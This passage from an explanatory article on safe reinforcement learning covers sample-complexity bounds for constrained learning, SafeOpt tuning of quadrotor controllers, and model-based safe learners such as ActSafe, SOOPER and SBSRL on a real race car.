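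In the third row, B limits how long the system takes, on average, to settle into its long-run behaviour. L limits how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost. (The paper calls L H, but it is not an episode length.) The strict goal again needs more data, by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is now the room per step. In the heating example, a room of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, so the factor is 1/0.1² = 100. The episode formula gives the same factor, (20/2)². Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds that contain 1/ζ², although the one that involves B applies only to learners that sample every action equally often.

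With three constraints instead of one, the relaxed requirement triples and the strict requirement grows 27-fold. Buckley and colleagues give these as upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce the strict requirement's cubic growth.

The strict algorithms in the first two rows also take ζ as an input, which few operators would know. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate ζ to within a factor of two. This takes about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples, no more than the strict goal requires.

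### From episodes to years

The heating controller has S = 10, A = 5 and H = 20. Suppose the user accepts an ε of 1, which is 5% of the highest possible reward, and the safest policy leaves a ζ of 2. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give the following.

| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 400,000 | 40 million |
| Interactions | 8 million | 800 million |
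| Time at 60 decisions a second | 37 hours | 154 days |
| Time at one decision per 5 minutes | 76 years | 7,600 years |

A robot that makes 60 decisions a second could reach the relaxed goal in two days and the strict goal in five months. A plant that makes one decision every five minutes could not reach either goal in a practical amount of time.

These figures omit large constants and are not forecasts. The bonus formula of Liu and colleagues contains multipliers of about 51 and 60, and a logarithm that comes to about 44 for the relaxed goal at 95% confidence. With those values, the agent has to try an action more than 2,600 times in the same state at the same step before the action's bonus falls below 20, the maximum total reward in an episode. Until then, the agent's observations of the action barely affect its plan.

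The formulas are more useful for comparing sets of requirements. Raising the budget by 2 raises ζ from 2 to 4 and cuts the strict requirement from 40 million episodes to 10 million. Accepting an ε of 2 reduces the number of episodes by the same amount. Cutting ζ to 0.2 instead raises it to 4 billion.

### Staying within the budget during training

"Strict" describes the policy that the algorithm returns. Training may still violate the constraint, and probably will at the start. Before it has any data, Liu and colleagues' algorithm assigns every policy a cost of zero and the highest possible reward, so the budget does not affect its first plans. The proof bounds the signed violation, in which episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

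Even the returned policy meets the budget only on average, because it is a mixture. The agent that alternated between costs of 45 and 5 under a budget of 25 would pass the strict test if it returned an even mixture of its two policies, but that mixture would still incur a cost of 45 in half the episodes.

*DOPE* keeps every training episode within the budget, with high probability, but it assumes more. The agent must have a fallback policy and know that policy's expected cost, which must be below the budget. Liu and colleagues subtract uncertainty from the estimated cost, but *DOPE* adds it, which makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous and could by itself stop the agent from exploring. To counter this, *DOPE* gives unfamiliar actions extra reward and plans with the most favourable model that fits the data.

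At first the agent may be too uncertain to certify any policy as safe, so it runs the fallback policy. If the fallback's expected cost is g below the budget, this phase lasts for about S²AH⁴/g² episodes. In the heating example with g = 2, that is 20 million episodes, which take 77 days at 60 decisions a second or 3,800 years at one decision every five minutes. Throughout this phase the agent is safe but performs no better than the fallback policy.

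*DOPE*'s bound on cumulative regret then implies about 8 billion episodes before the average loss falls to 1, which is 200 times the strict figure in the table. No proof shows that safety during learning requires this many episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute part of *DOPE*'s larger bound to loose steps in its analysis.

Simulations in *DOPE* show how differently two safe learners can perform. In one task, an agent streams media over a fast or a slow connection and may use the fast one for an average of at most five of the ten steps in an episode. The fallback policy used a fifth of this budget. Both *DOPE* and an earlier safe algorithm, OptPessLP, always stayed within the limit. *DOPE*'s losses levelled off after the fallback phase, while OptPessLP kept returning to the fallback policy for long stretches and its losses kept growing at a steady rate. A third algorithm, which was allowed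 to break the limit during training, learned fastest but broke it often.

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) gives another method that stays within the budget throughout, for systems without resets. E4 calls a state known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results. In known states, the agent either follows its best policy or heads for an unknown state. In unknown states, it tries whichever action it has used least. It continues until another trial could, in the worst case, leave too little of the budget to get back, then switches to an escape policy that returns to known states.

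This requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent needs an upper limit on the cost of a single step and a set of plausible models that very probably contains the true one. It must be able to reach any state from any other in a limited number of steps. It also needs low-cost policies that keep it in known states after each trip.

In an example from Bossens and Bishop, the budget is 25, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.98. The agent can spend 21 steps in unknown states, at least 18 of them trying actions. It then has to follow a low-cost policy for 196 steps before it can enter unknown states again, so it spends most of its time following that policy.

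E4 provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, so the time needed grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially, but the power can be high. The number of visits that make a state known grows as (STG/ε)⁴, where S is the number of states, T is the planning horizon and G is the highest possible total reward or cost. With ten states, an ε of 1, and the values from the paper's example (T = 196 and G of about 50), this is roughly 10²⁰ visits to each state. At 60 decisions a second, the visits to all ten states would take about 500 billion years.

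### Do worst-case bounds matter for real systems?

Real systems are arguably very different from these tables. The simulated heat pump of Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues had 19 numbers in its state. Dividing each into ten bands would create 10¹⁹ states, yet a standard learner needed only about 5,000 decisions. The tasks in the lower-bound proofs are hard because one altered probability could be anywhere in the table. In a house, the effect of heating at 18 °C is a good guide to its effect at 19 °C, and the building responds in much the same way at every step. An agent that uses this regularity needs to estimate only a few parameters instead of thousands of separate rows.

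The objection is right about S and A, so the formulas cannot predict how long a real system will take to learn. It is much weaker for ζ, because the example with two actions has no large table to simplify, yet a small error in the cost still causes a loss of reward that grows as ζ shrinks. A better model of the house can reduce the error, but it cannot widen the gap between the safest policy's cost and the budget. The bounds therefore distinguish what an engineer can gain by knowing the system from what depends on the safety requirement.

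An operator can roughly estimate that room before learning starts. If logged data show that the existing controller averages a cost of 3 against a budget of 5, then ζ is at least 2, and the controller could serve as a fallback policy with that margin. If even the most cautious way of running the plant uses almost the whole budget, the operator should expect strict learning to be slow with any algorithm, and might do better to renegotiate the budget first.

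## Tuning a quadrotor safely, and why safety alone can be useless

An agent can skip most of the table if control engineers write much of its policy in advance. For a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, they can write a formula that tilts it toward its destination and leave the agent to find good values for only a few numbers, such as how far to tilt for each metre off course. Each combination of values, or *setting*, is one policy, and each test flight is one episode.

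*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 papers with experiments on real hardware, treats this kind of tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. Such tuning typically adjusts fewer than ten parameters and may need only tens of experiments, whereas a deep neural network has thousands or millions of parameters and typically needs millions of interactions. But the result can never be better than the best version of the formula the engineers chose.

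Some settings will still crash the aircraft. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting while trying only those it can certify as safe.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Let f(x) be the performance of setting x, which the learner can measure only through noisy trials. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidate settings, including at least one that the engineers already know is safe, and assumptions about how smoothly f changes between similar settings.

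Each round begins with an estimate. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts the performance of untried settings from the results of similar ones. For every setting it gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near past trials and large far from them. SafeOpt turns these into an interval with a lower and an upper end:

**l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)  and  u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)**

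The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, the true performance lies inside every interval in every round.

The second step updates the safe set. SafeOpt assumes a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that performance can change per unit of distance between two settings. If setting x performs at least as well as l(x), a setting at distance D from it performs at least as well as l(x) − L·D. A setting x that is already in the safe set therefore certifies every setting x′ for which

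**l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h**

SafeOpt then identifies two groups within the safe set. *Expanders* are settings whose trial might certify new settings as safe. To find them, the algorithm checks whether a trial at x that returned the upper end u(x) would certify any setting outside the safe set. *Maximisers* are settings that might be the best, because their upper ends are at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.

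The search next tries the setting with the widest interval in either group, uses the result to narrow the intervals, and repeats. Once no interval in the two groups is wider than a tolerance ε, it can stop and return the setting whose interval has the highest lower end.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to 351 electrical stimulations. A standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose stimulations below the safety threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe ones.

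### Thirty test flights

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) first applied the method to a real robot. In each test flight, a small commercial quadrotor had five seconds to move one metre to a new position. Its control formula multiplied the position error by one number and the velocity by another, then added the results to get the tilt angle. The performance score penalised errors in position, speed, tilt and rotation, as well as large control commands.

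The candidates were 10,000 pairs of numbers between −0.6 and 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive values, which are certain to cause crashes. With the starting pair, −0.4 and −0.4, the quadrotor flew stably but performed poorly.

The researchers set the safety threshold below the starting performance by a margin of 5% of the starting controller's cost. Without a margin, SafeOpt could not have certified even the closest neighbours of the starting pair as safe, and the safe set would never have grown.

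After 30 flights the algorithm had found a pair that moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly, and had tried no pair below the threshold. The first three flights used nearly identical pairs to establish where the safe region lay. Later flights tested more varied pairs to enlarge the region, then pairs close to the best one. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the same approach without the safety rule, would have started with the pair it was least certain about (0.1 and 0.1), which makes the quadrotor unstable.

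The 30 flights took two and a half minutes of test time and involved about 10,500 control decisions. That is roughly a thousandth of the number Ray and colleagues used to train the simplest robots in Safety Gym, but engineers had supplied most of the quadrotor's policy in advance. Thirty safe flights are also limited evidence of safety. If each flight independently had a 9.5% chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about one time in twenty.

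### The crash

The same researchers did crash a quadrotor while tuning a more elaborate controller. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) describes the controller as a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for how quickly the quadrotor corrects an error and one for how strongly it damps its swings. The score was the average distance from the desired position, and at first it was also the only measure of safety.

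Faster corrections reduced the distance, so the algorithm certified increasingly aggressive settings as safe. But aggressive settings also amplify measurement noise, and the position error did not reveal this in advance. The quadrotor crashed, and the researchers stopped the run. The crash caused an abrupt drop in performance, which the smoothness assumptions rule out.

They then added a second constraint, which limited the quadrotor's rotation to 0.5 radians per second. Rapid rotation is a sign of oscillation, which happens before a crash. SafeOpt can handle several constraints by certifying a setting only if it satisfies all of them. With this limit, the search stopped expanding before it reached dangerous settings. It still improved performance by increasing the damping, which made slightly faster corrections safe.

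Berkenkamp and colleagues also tuned the controller for flying in a circle at one metre per second, again without an unsafe trial. They then treated speed as an additional input to the Gaussian process, so results at one speed helped certify settings for a slightly higher one. This let them raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second, above which no setting met the limits.

### Later uses, and why the parameters must be few

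*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have since applied SafeOpt and its variants to automated deep brain stimulation and to a particle accelerator. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) mentions ongoing work on a tracking controller for cars. In all these cases, a trial is expensive and a bad one may do lasting damage.

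SafeOpt does not extend easily to many parameters. It checks every setting in a list of candidates. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings and six give a trillion. The number of trials in its theoretical guarantee also rises in proportion to the number of settings it can reach. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that choosing a suitable Gaussian process is difficult with many parameters, because someone has to decide in advance how quickly performance may change with each one.

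One variant replaces the list with a swarm of moving candidate points, but its safety guarantee is only heuristic. Fiedler and colleagues propose another, LoS-GP-UCB, which searches a continuous range and works with a moderate number of parameters. Tuning a neural network with thousands of weights is still far beyond these methods.

### A safe learner that never improves

A simpler learner could have matched the quadrotor's safety record by flying all 30 tests with the starting pair. The engineers already knew that pair was safe, so this learner would need no Gaussian process or Lipschitz constant, and its guarantee would be stronger than SafeOpt's, but it would learn nothing. In benchmark terms, its excess violation would be zero and its cumulative regret would grow by the same amount in every episode.

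This is a problem for any claim that a learning method is useful because it is provably safe. The promise "no trial will be unsafe" limits what the learner does, and a learner can always keep it by doing nothing new. A useful method needs a second promise about performance. The theorem of Sui and colleagues contains both. With probability at least 1 − δ,

**safety:  f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t**

**progress:  f(x̂) ≥ f\* − ε after at most t\* rounds**

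where xₜ is the setting tried in round t and x̂ is the one the algorithm would return. The target f\* is not the best performance of all safe settings. It is the best among those that a learner could certify one after another from the start, if it measured each of them with an error of at most ε.

The second promise can therefore be met without any improvement. If nothing beyond the start is reachable, the start is the best reachable setting, so a learner that never moves satisfies both promises. An operator also has to check whether any reachable setting beats the existing controller, and whether t\* rounds fit into the time available.

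In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues simplified the algorithm by dropping the Lipschitz constant and certifying every setting whose confidence interval had its lower end above the threshold. They prove that this version is still safe if the intervals are correct, but say that it is difficult to prove that it explores everything it could reach.

A learner can stall because it never tries to enlarge its safe set. Sui and colleagues showed this with SAFE-UCB, which certifies settings exactly as SafeOpt does but always tries the one with the highest upper end. Suppose the best certified setting has a performance of 3, and a setting at the edge of the safe set has an upper end of 2. SAFE-UCB keeps choosing the first, even if a trial at the edge would have led to a setting worth 5. On 100 random test functions, it sometimes got stuck, and on average it ended further from the best reachable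 setting than SafeOpt did. Vignola and colleagues point out that methods that learn a model of the system's dynamics face the same difficulty.

SafeOpt avoids this trap by considering expanders every time it chooses a trial. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a method that first enlarges the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it, and reports better results than SafeOpt. But enlarging the set can waste trials where performance is poor, and no choice of trials helps if the assumptions or the system itself stop the set from growing.

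### From setting 2 to setting 9

A small example shows how much depends on the assumptions. A controller has one adjustable setting, between 0 and 10, and a setting is safe if its safety value is at least 0. The value is 1 everywhere, so every setting is safe, but the learner isn't given this information. It has measured the starting setting, 2, and the operator wants it to certify setting 9. Measurements contain no noise.

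A trial that returns 1 certifies everything within a distance of 1/L, because the value can fall by at most L per unit. If L is 1, the measurement at the start certifies everything up to 3. A trial at 3 then certifies everything up to 4, and so on, until the sixth trial, at 8, certifies setting 9. In general, covering the distance of 7 takes 7L steps, the first of which comes from the measurement at the start.

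| Assumed L | Distance certified per trial | Further trials | At 5 seconds per trial | At one week per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 30 seconds | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13 | 65 seconds | 3 months |
| 10 | 0.1 | 69 | just under 6 minutes | 16 months |

The system is the same in all three rows, and no trial is unsafe. Only the assumption differs, and a cautious one requires more than eleven times as many trials. A quadrotor can run the extra trials in a few minutes, but a heat pump that tests each setting for a week would need two winters.

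The learner in the table was also given the right direction to search. Without that information, SafeOpt would spend some of its trials on settings below 2. With two parameters, the safe region it has to expand would be an area rather than a line.

The distance per trial also depends on the margin between the measured value and the threshold, since a trial certifies a distance of (value − threshold)/L. If the operator raises the threshold from 0 to 0.9, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and even with L = 1 the learner needs 69 trials. The margin plays much the same role as the Slater constant in small decision problems. With no margin, the learner can never leave its starting point, which is why the quadrotor's threshold could not equal its starting performance. The problem is worse still when the constraints are so strict that no action satisfies them all.

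Noise reduces the margin. If the learner knows each value only to within 0.5, it has to assume the value is 0.5, so each step covers half the distance. With L = 1 it then needs results from 13 further settings instead of six, and probably several trials at each to reach that precision. If it knows the values only to within 1, it cannot certify any new setting as safe.

### An unsafe gap

Suppose some settings in the middle are dangerous. The safety value is still 1 up to setting 4, but then falls steadily to −0.5 at setting 5.5 and rises steadily to 1 at setting 7. Settings between 5 and 6 are unsafe, and setting 9 is as safe as before. The value never changes by more than 1 per unit, so L = 1 is correct.

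The learner gets from 2 to 4 as before, and its trial at 4 certifies everything up to 5. A trial at 4.5 returns 0.5, which also certifies everything up to 5, and a trial at 5 returns 0, which certifies nothing new. The safe set therefore ends at 5 however many trials the learner runs. With L = 2, the learner would never reach 5, because each trial would cover only half of the remaining distance.

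Even a better algorithm could not cross the gap if it relied only on a correct L and never accepted a risk. A trial certifies other settings according to their distance from the one tested, so a result good enough to certify setting 6 from below would also certify every setting in between, including the unsafe ones. Sui and colleagues build this limit into their definition of f\*, and under their theorem the learner at setting 5 would be a success.

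If we assumed a smaller L, the learner could get past the dangerous settings, but the safety guarantee would no longer hold. With L = 0.2, the measurement at setting 2 would certify every setting up to 7 as safe, so the next trial could be at 5.5, the most dangerous setting.

An operator who suspects a gap has to help the learner get past it. A simulator or an older machine may supply a second safe starting point on the far side. Changing another parameter at the same time may open a path around the gap. Fiedler and colleagues also mention a variant by Baumann and colleagues that can switch to a backup controller during a trial. If the backup reliably takes over before harm occurs, the learner can test settings it has not certified as safe.

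### Who knows how smooth the system is?

Both promises depend on knowing how smooth the performance function is, and this requirement is the most contested part of the method. Besides L, SafeOpt needs an upper bound B on the function's *RKHS norm* (the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions associated with the chosen Gaussian process). Roughly, the norm is small for a function that varies gently and large for one with many sharp changes. SafeOpt uses B to calculate the multiplier β, which sets the width of the intervals.

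The original formula gives very wide intervals. In round t, Sui and colleagues' multiplier is

**β = √(2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ))**

where γ measures how much t trials could reveal about the function. Even if γ were only 1 and B were negligible, β would be about 390 in round 30 at 99% confidence. Intervals that extend 390 standard deviations in each direction would certify almost nothing, and the learner would stay near its start. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 on the quadrotor. Fiedler and colleagues found that every earlier implementation they knew of had used a rule of thumb of this kind, which cancels the theoretical guarantee. The 30 clean flights are therefore a good experimental result but do not confirm the theorem.

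Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew. They compared the multiplier of 2 with a newer formula that still requires B but gives much narrower intervals than the original. At the confidence level they chose for that formula, at most about 100 runs should have contained an unsafe trial.

| How the learner set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
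|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, B too low | 1,338 |
| Newer formula, B correct | 0 |

The newer formula solves the first problem, but the second row shows that it still depends on a good value of B. Fiedler and colleagues searched the mathematical literature on the norm and found no way to derive a numerical bound from what engineers normally know about a machine. Engineers also can't find B by trying several values on the machine, because the trials have to be safe from the beginning. A very high value can stop exploration altogether, and without a way to estimate the norm, nobody can tell whether a value is high.

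Berkenkamp and colleagues had argued, more pragmatically, that the settings of the Gaussian process have intuitive meanings, and that an engineer can choose cautious ones and accept slower learning. For the quadrotor, they kept the *length-scale*, the distance over which performance may change substantially, at 0.05 in a range 0.7 wide throughout the flights. Their advice is reasonable for someone who can make more flights, but it leaves open how cautious the settings need to be. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) shows the same trade-off in simulated mobile phone networks, where a longer length-scale led to more exploration and a higher risk of unsafe antenna settings.

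Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is LoSBO, which uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. It certifies settings by a separate rule. If a trial at x returned the measurement y, and noise can never exceed E, the trial certifies every x′ for which

**y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h**

If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. A poor Gaussian process can slow the search but can't make it dangerous. However, SafeOpt's proof of progress doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, but it performed well in their experiments and they saw no such failures.

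LoSBO also still needs L to be specified. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can interpret L as a maximum rate of change and obtain it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues found a suitable L hard to specify, so they left it out. The quadrotor's crash illustrates the difficulty, because tracking error hardly changed between many settings and then jumped. A correct L would have had to be enormous, and the safe set would then barely have grown. Limiting rotation speed was a better remedy than choosing L more carefully.

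Another approach is to estimate the norm during learning. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the trials so far, calculate the norm of each, and set B to a value near the highest. As trials accumulate, the random functions resemble the real one more closely and the estimate tightens. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions, which lets it explore faster where the function changes slowly. Tokmak and colleagues prove that the algorithm is safe with high probability and use it to tune a real inverted pendulum.

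The proof assumes that the real function's norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. An engineer with a single machine has no obvious way to check this. If the real function has a sharp drop that the early trials missed, the random functions may miss it too.

The question remains open. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes the norm is known. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates it from samples, but one of its examples uses 50 data points, more than the quadrotor needed for its entire search.

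The missing constant matters more when a failed trial has worse consequences. Fiedler and colleagues note that if a robot's crash ends an experiment without breaking anything, a few crashes may be acceptable, because bolder exploration can lead to a better final policy. They recommend algorithms designed to tolerate crashes for such cases, and reserve SafeOpt and its relatives for systems where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable.

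## A model race car that learns on the track

SafeOpt tuned two numbers in a quadrotor's control formula, but a neural network that steers a car has thousands of weights. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Andreas Krause, who had also worked on the quadrotor, developed three newer algorithms called ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL. These keep SafeOpt's central rule that the agent tries only what it can certify as safe from what it already knows. SafeOpt estimates how well each setting performs, whereas the newer algorithms estimate how the system responds to each action. From this they calculate how any policy would perform, however many weights it has. SOOPER and SBSRL have learned on a real remote-controlled race car.

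### Practising inside a learned model

After each real episode, the agent fits a model to all its data so far. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state. The agent can then try out changes to its policy in imagined episodes and keep those that score well, which takes computing time but no driving.

Real driving is needed only to show how the car responds. The data is useful for every policy the agent considers later, including policies very different from the one that collected it. A SafeOpt test flight, by contrast, gives information only about similar settings. The simulated heat pump saved time in the same way as the car, learning in 5 weeks instead of 30.

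A model fitted to little data will be wrong in places, and a policy trained on it may steer the car toward those places because the model wrongly predicts high rewards there. The model therefore supplies both a prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each state s and action a. The agent treats every system that stays within β·σ of the prediction as *plausible*. These systems nearly agree where the car has driven often, but can differ widely elsewhere.

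All three algorithms use this uncertainty to estimate cost pessimistically, assuming that whatever they don't know will turn out badly. They also use it to decide where to go, favouring places where the model is uncertain because data from there will improve it the most. *DOPE* combined optimism and pessimism in a similar way for small tables, but a table can't carry over what the agent learned at one speed to a slightly higher one.

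### Why ActSafe may perform badly at first

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) splits training into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task. It considers only policies that would stay within the budget under the worst plausible model, and runs the one expected to pass through the states and actions where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the data reduce this uncertainty, the worst-case costs fall and more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts to maximise reward under the same pessimistic constraint.

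As and colleagues first tested this with Gaussian processes on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without a constraint. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than either, which they attribute to its pessimism.

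They then trained neural networks on Safety Gym tasks from camera images, with the usual 1,000-step episodes and budget of 25. Each run lasted 5 million steps, or about 23 hours at 60 decisions a second. ActSafe broke the constraint much less than earlier methods and got slightly less reward than the best of them. But it spent the first 200,000 steps warming up without enforcing the constraint, which on a physical robot would mean 56 minutes of possibly unsafe driving.

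In one experiment, the safety constraint even reduced the data needed. On a cart-pole task that gives a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the centre, ActSafe had learned enough after a million steps of exploration. OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored unsafe states irrelevant to the task.

ActSafe's weakness is that it gives up reward in its first stage. A heating agent built this way could spend weeks switching between the coldest and warmest temperatures that the occupants accept, because these would reveal the most about the house. It would break no constraint, but the electricity bill might be very high. ActSafe's theorem covers the reward only after exploration ends. The first stage can also waste data, because the agent learns about every safe policy, including those that no one would want to use.

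### How SOOPER decides who drives

SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, pursues reward from the first episode. It starts with a fallback policy that meets the budget under every initially plausible model. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or on logged data by penalising it for entering states where the model is unreliable.

During a real episode, the learned policy proposes an action. Before the car carries it out, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the car takes this action and the fallback policy drives from then on. The learned policy may act only if

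**c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d**

Here d is the budget and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. The forecast Q adds an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost of every future step:

**Q(s, a) = E[(c₀ + λσ₀) + γ(c₁ + λσ₁) + γ²(c₂ + λσ₂) + …]**

with the steps counted from the proposed action, and σ₀, σ₁ and so on for the model's uncertainty at each of them. If λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, so the agent doesn't have to search for that model.

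With a budget of 15 and no discounting, the check might go as follows.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a familiar line | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Learned policy |
| Enter a narrow gap between tyres | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | Fallback policy |
| Enter the same gap after more driving nearby | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Learned policy |

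The predicted cost of the gap never changed. The car may enter it later because the agent has become more certain of the prediction.

After the episode, the agent updates its model and its forecast, then improves the learned policy in imagined runs. An imagined run ends when the fallback policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a final reward, which is a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. A policy that keeps triggering the switch to the fallback therefore earns little more than the fallback would, so the agent learns to avoid the switch wherever it can safely earn more. These rules build the safety constraint into the imagined runs, so a standard learning algorithm can train the policy.

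When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the fallback policy, and costs stayed high on both the cart-pole and a simulated race car. With the endings, the fallback policy took over less and less often during training.

The last ingredient is a bonus. In the imagined runs the agent maximises

**reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ**

summed over the run. One part of the bonus encourages the search for better policies, and the other encourages trips that will enlarge the set of safe ones. ActSafe needed a separate stage for this. On the cart-pole, a moderate bonus worked best. With a small one the agent didn't explore enough, and with a large one it gave up too much reward for information.

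### What the proofs guarantee

The safety proof follows the logic of the switch. Suppose the fallback policy takes over at step 40. The check at step 39 had already shown that the cost so far, plus that action, plus the fallback policy's pessimistic cost afterwards, came to less than the budget. If the real car is one of the plausible systems, its expected cost can't be higher than this forecast. Writing Cₙ for the expected discounted cost of episode n, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

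**Cₙ ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N**

They also bound the cumulative regret:

**cumulative regret after N episodes ≤ constant · Γ^(7/2) · √N**

The *information gain* Γ is the most one could learn about the system from the data. It is small for systems that respond smoothly and grows as data accumulate. If it stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. Under this bound, the number of episodes needed for a given average loss rises with the seventh power of Γ, so a system with twice the information gain could need 128 times as many episodes.

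ActSafe has no such bound. With one, an agent could still perform badly in its first week, but it couldn't keep performing badly, provided Γ grows slowly enough.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies on five tasks, then changed the physics, such as the length of the pole or the strength of the motors. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that stayed within the budget.

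Another test shows how much the starting policy speeds up learning. The researchers took a Safety Gym task and halved the radius of the goal, which makes it harder to find. SOOPER began with a policy trained on the larger goal. A variant used that policy only as a fallback and had to learn to drive from scratch. It failed to converge within 200 episodes, which would take 56 minutes at 60 decisions a second if each episode had the standard 1,000 steps. A third agent started from the same trained policy but could respond to danger only by braking. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A good fallback policy therefore both prevents accidents and takes the agent to places worth learning about.

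### Many models instead of one penalty

Vignola and colleagues object to two features of SOOPER. Its penalty on uncertainty can make the agent too cautious, and its exploration bonus requires careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, replaces both with constraints.

At the start, it draws M complete models at random from those that fit its prior knowledge. After each episode it clips every model to the range that the data still allow. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

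**cost in model m ≤ d − Δ for every m = 1, …, M**

**total uncertainty along the run ≥ q**

The margin Δ covers the difference between the real system and the nearest of the M models. Suppose three models predict costs of 6, 9 and 17 for some policy, with a budget of 15 and a negligible margin. The average is below 11, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the budget. If later data lower the third prediction to 12, SBSRL can accept the policy.

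The second constraint replaces the bonus. If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through enough unfamiliar states, the agent just pursues reward. Otherwise, it must choose a policy that visits more of them. On the pendulum, the most rewarding policy satisfied the constraint in the first episode, and SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent three or five episodes purely on exploration.

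The constraint also tells the agent when to stop. Once no safe policy can collect uncertainty q, there is little left to learn about any of them. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode stays within the budget and this point comes after at most n episodes, where n is the smallest number with

**n ≥ constant · Γ³ / ε²**

The final policy is then within ε of the best one that the agent could reach through a continuous series of policies that are all safe by a small margin. Like SafeOpt, the agent may never reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. Unlike Wendl and colleagues, they don't bound the reward lost during learning.

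In the proofs for both ActSafe and SBSRL, the constant in this formula contains the sixth power of the episode length T. For an episode of 300 decisions with a reward of at most 1 each, and an ε of 5% of the maximum total reward, T⁶/ε² alone is about 3 trillion episodes, which would take half a million years at five seconds each. The bound shows that learning ends, but it is no use for estimating how much track time the car needs.

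### On the track

The agent sets the real car's steering and throttle 60 times a second. The car has to drive around tyres to reach its goal. Motion-capture cameras track its position, and both the cameras and the motors respond with a delay. To cope with the delay, Vignola and colleagues give the agent a short history of measurements and commands, which turns a state of 7 numbers and an action of 2 into an input of 45.

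Hitting a tyre adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at the time, so a crash at speed uses far more of the budget than a gentle touch. In the SBSRL test, the researchers set the budget at 15 to allow minor contacts.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's fallback policy in a simulator based on the car's physics, then continued training on the track. They ran the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. They got a similar result, also with five seeds, when they replaced the simulator with 25,000 logged transitions from the real car.

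The car can double its reward without doubling its speed. It earns reward for progress toward the goal, gets a bonus while it is close to the goal, and loses reward for large or abrupt commands. Arriving a little sooner can therefore add a lot of reward. The starting policy was also deliberately cautious, so it is easier to beat than a controller engineers had tuned for speed.

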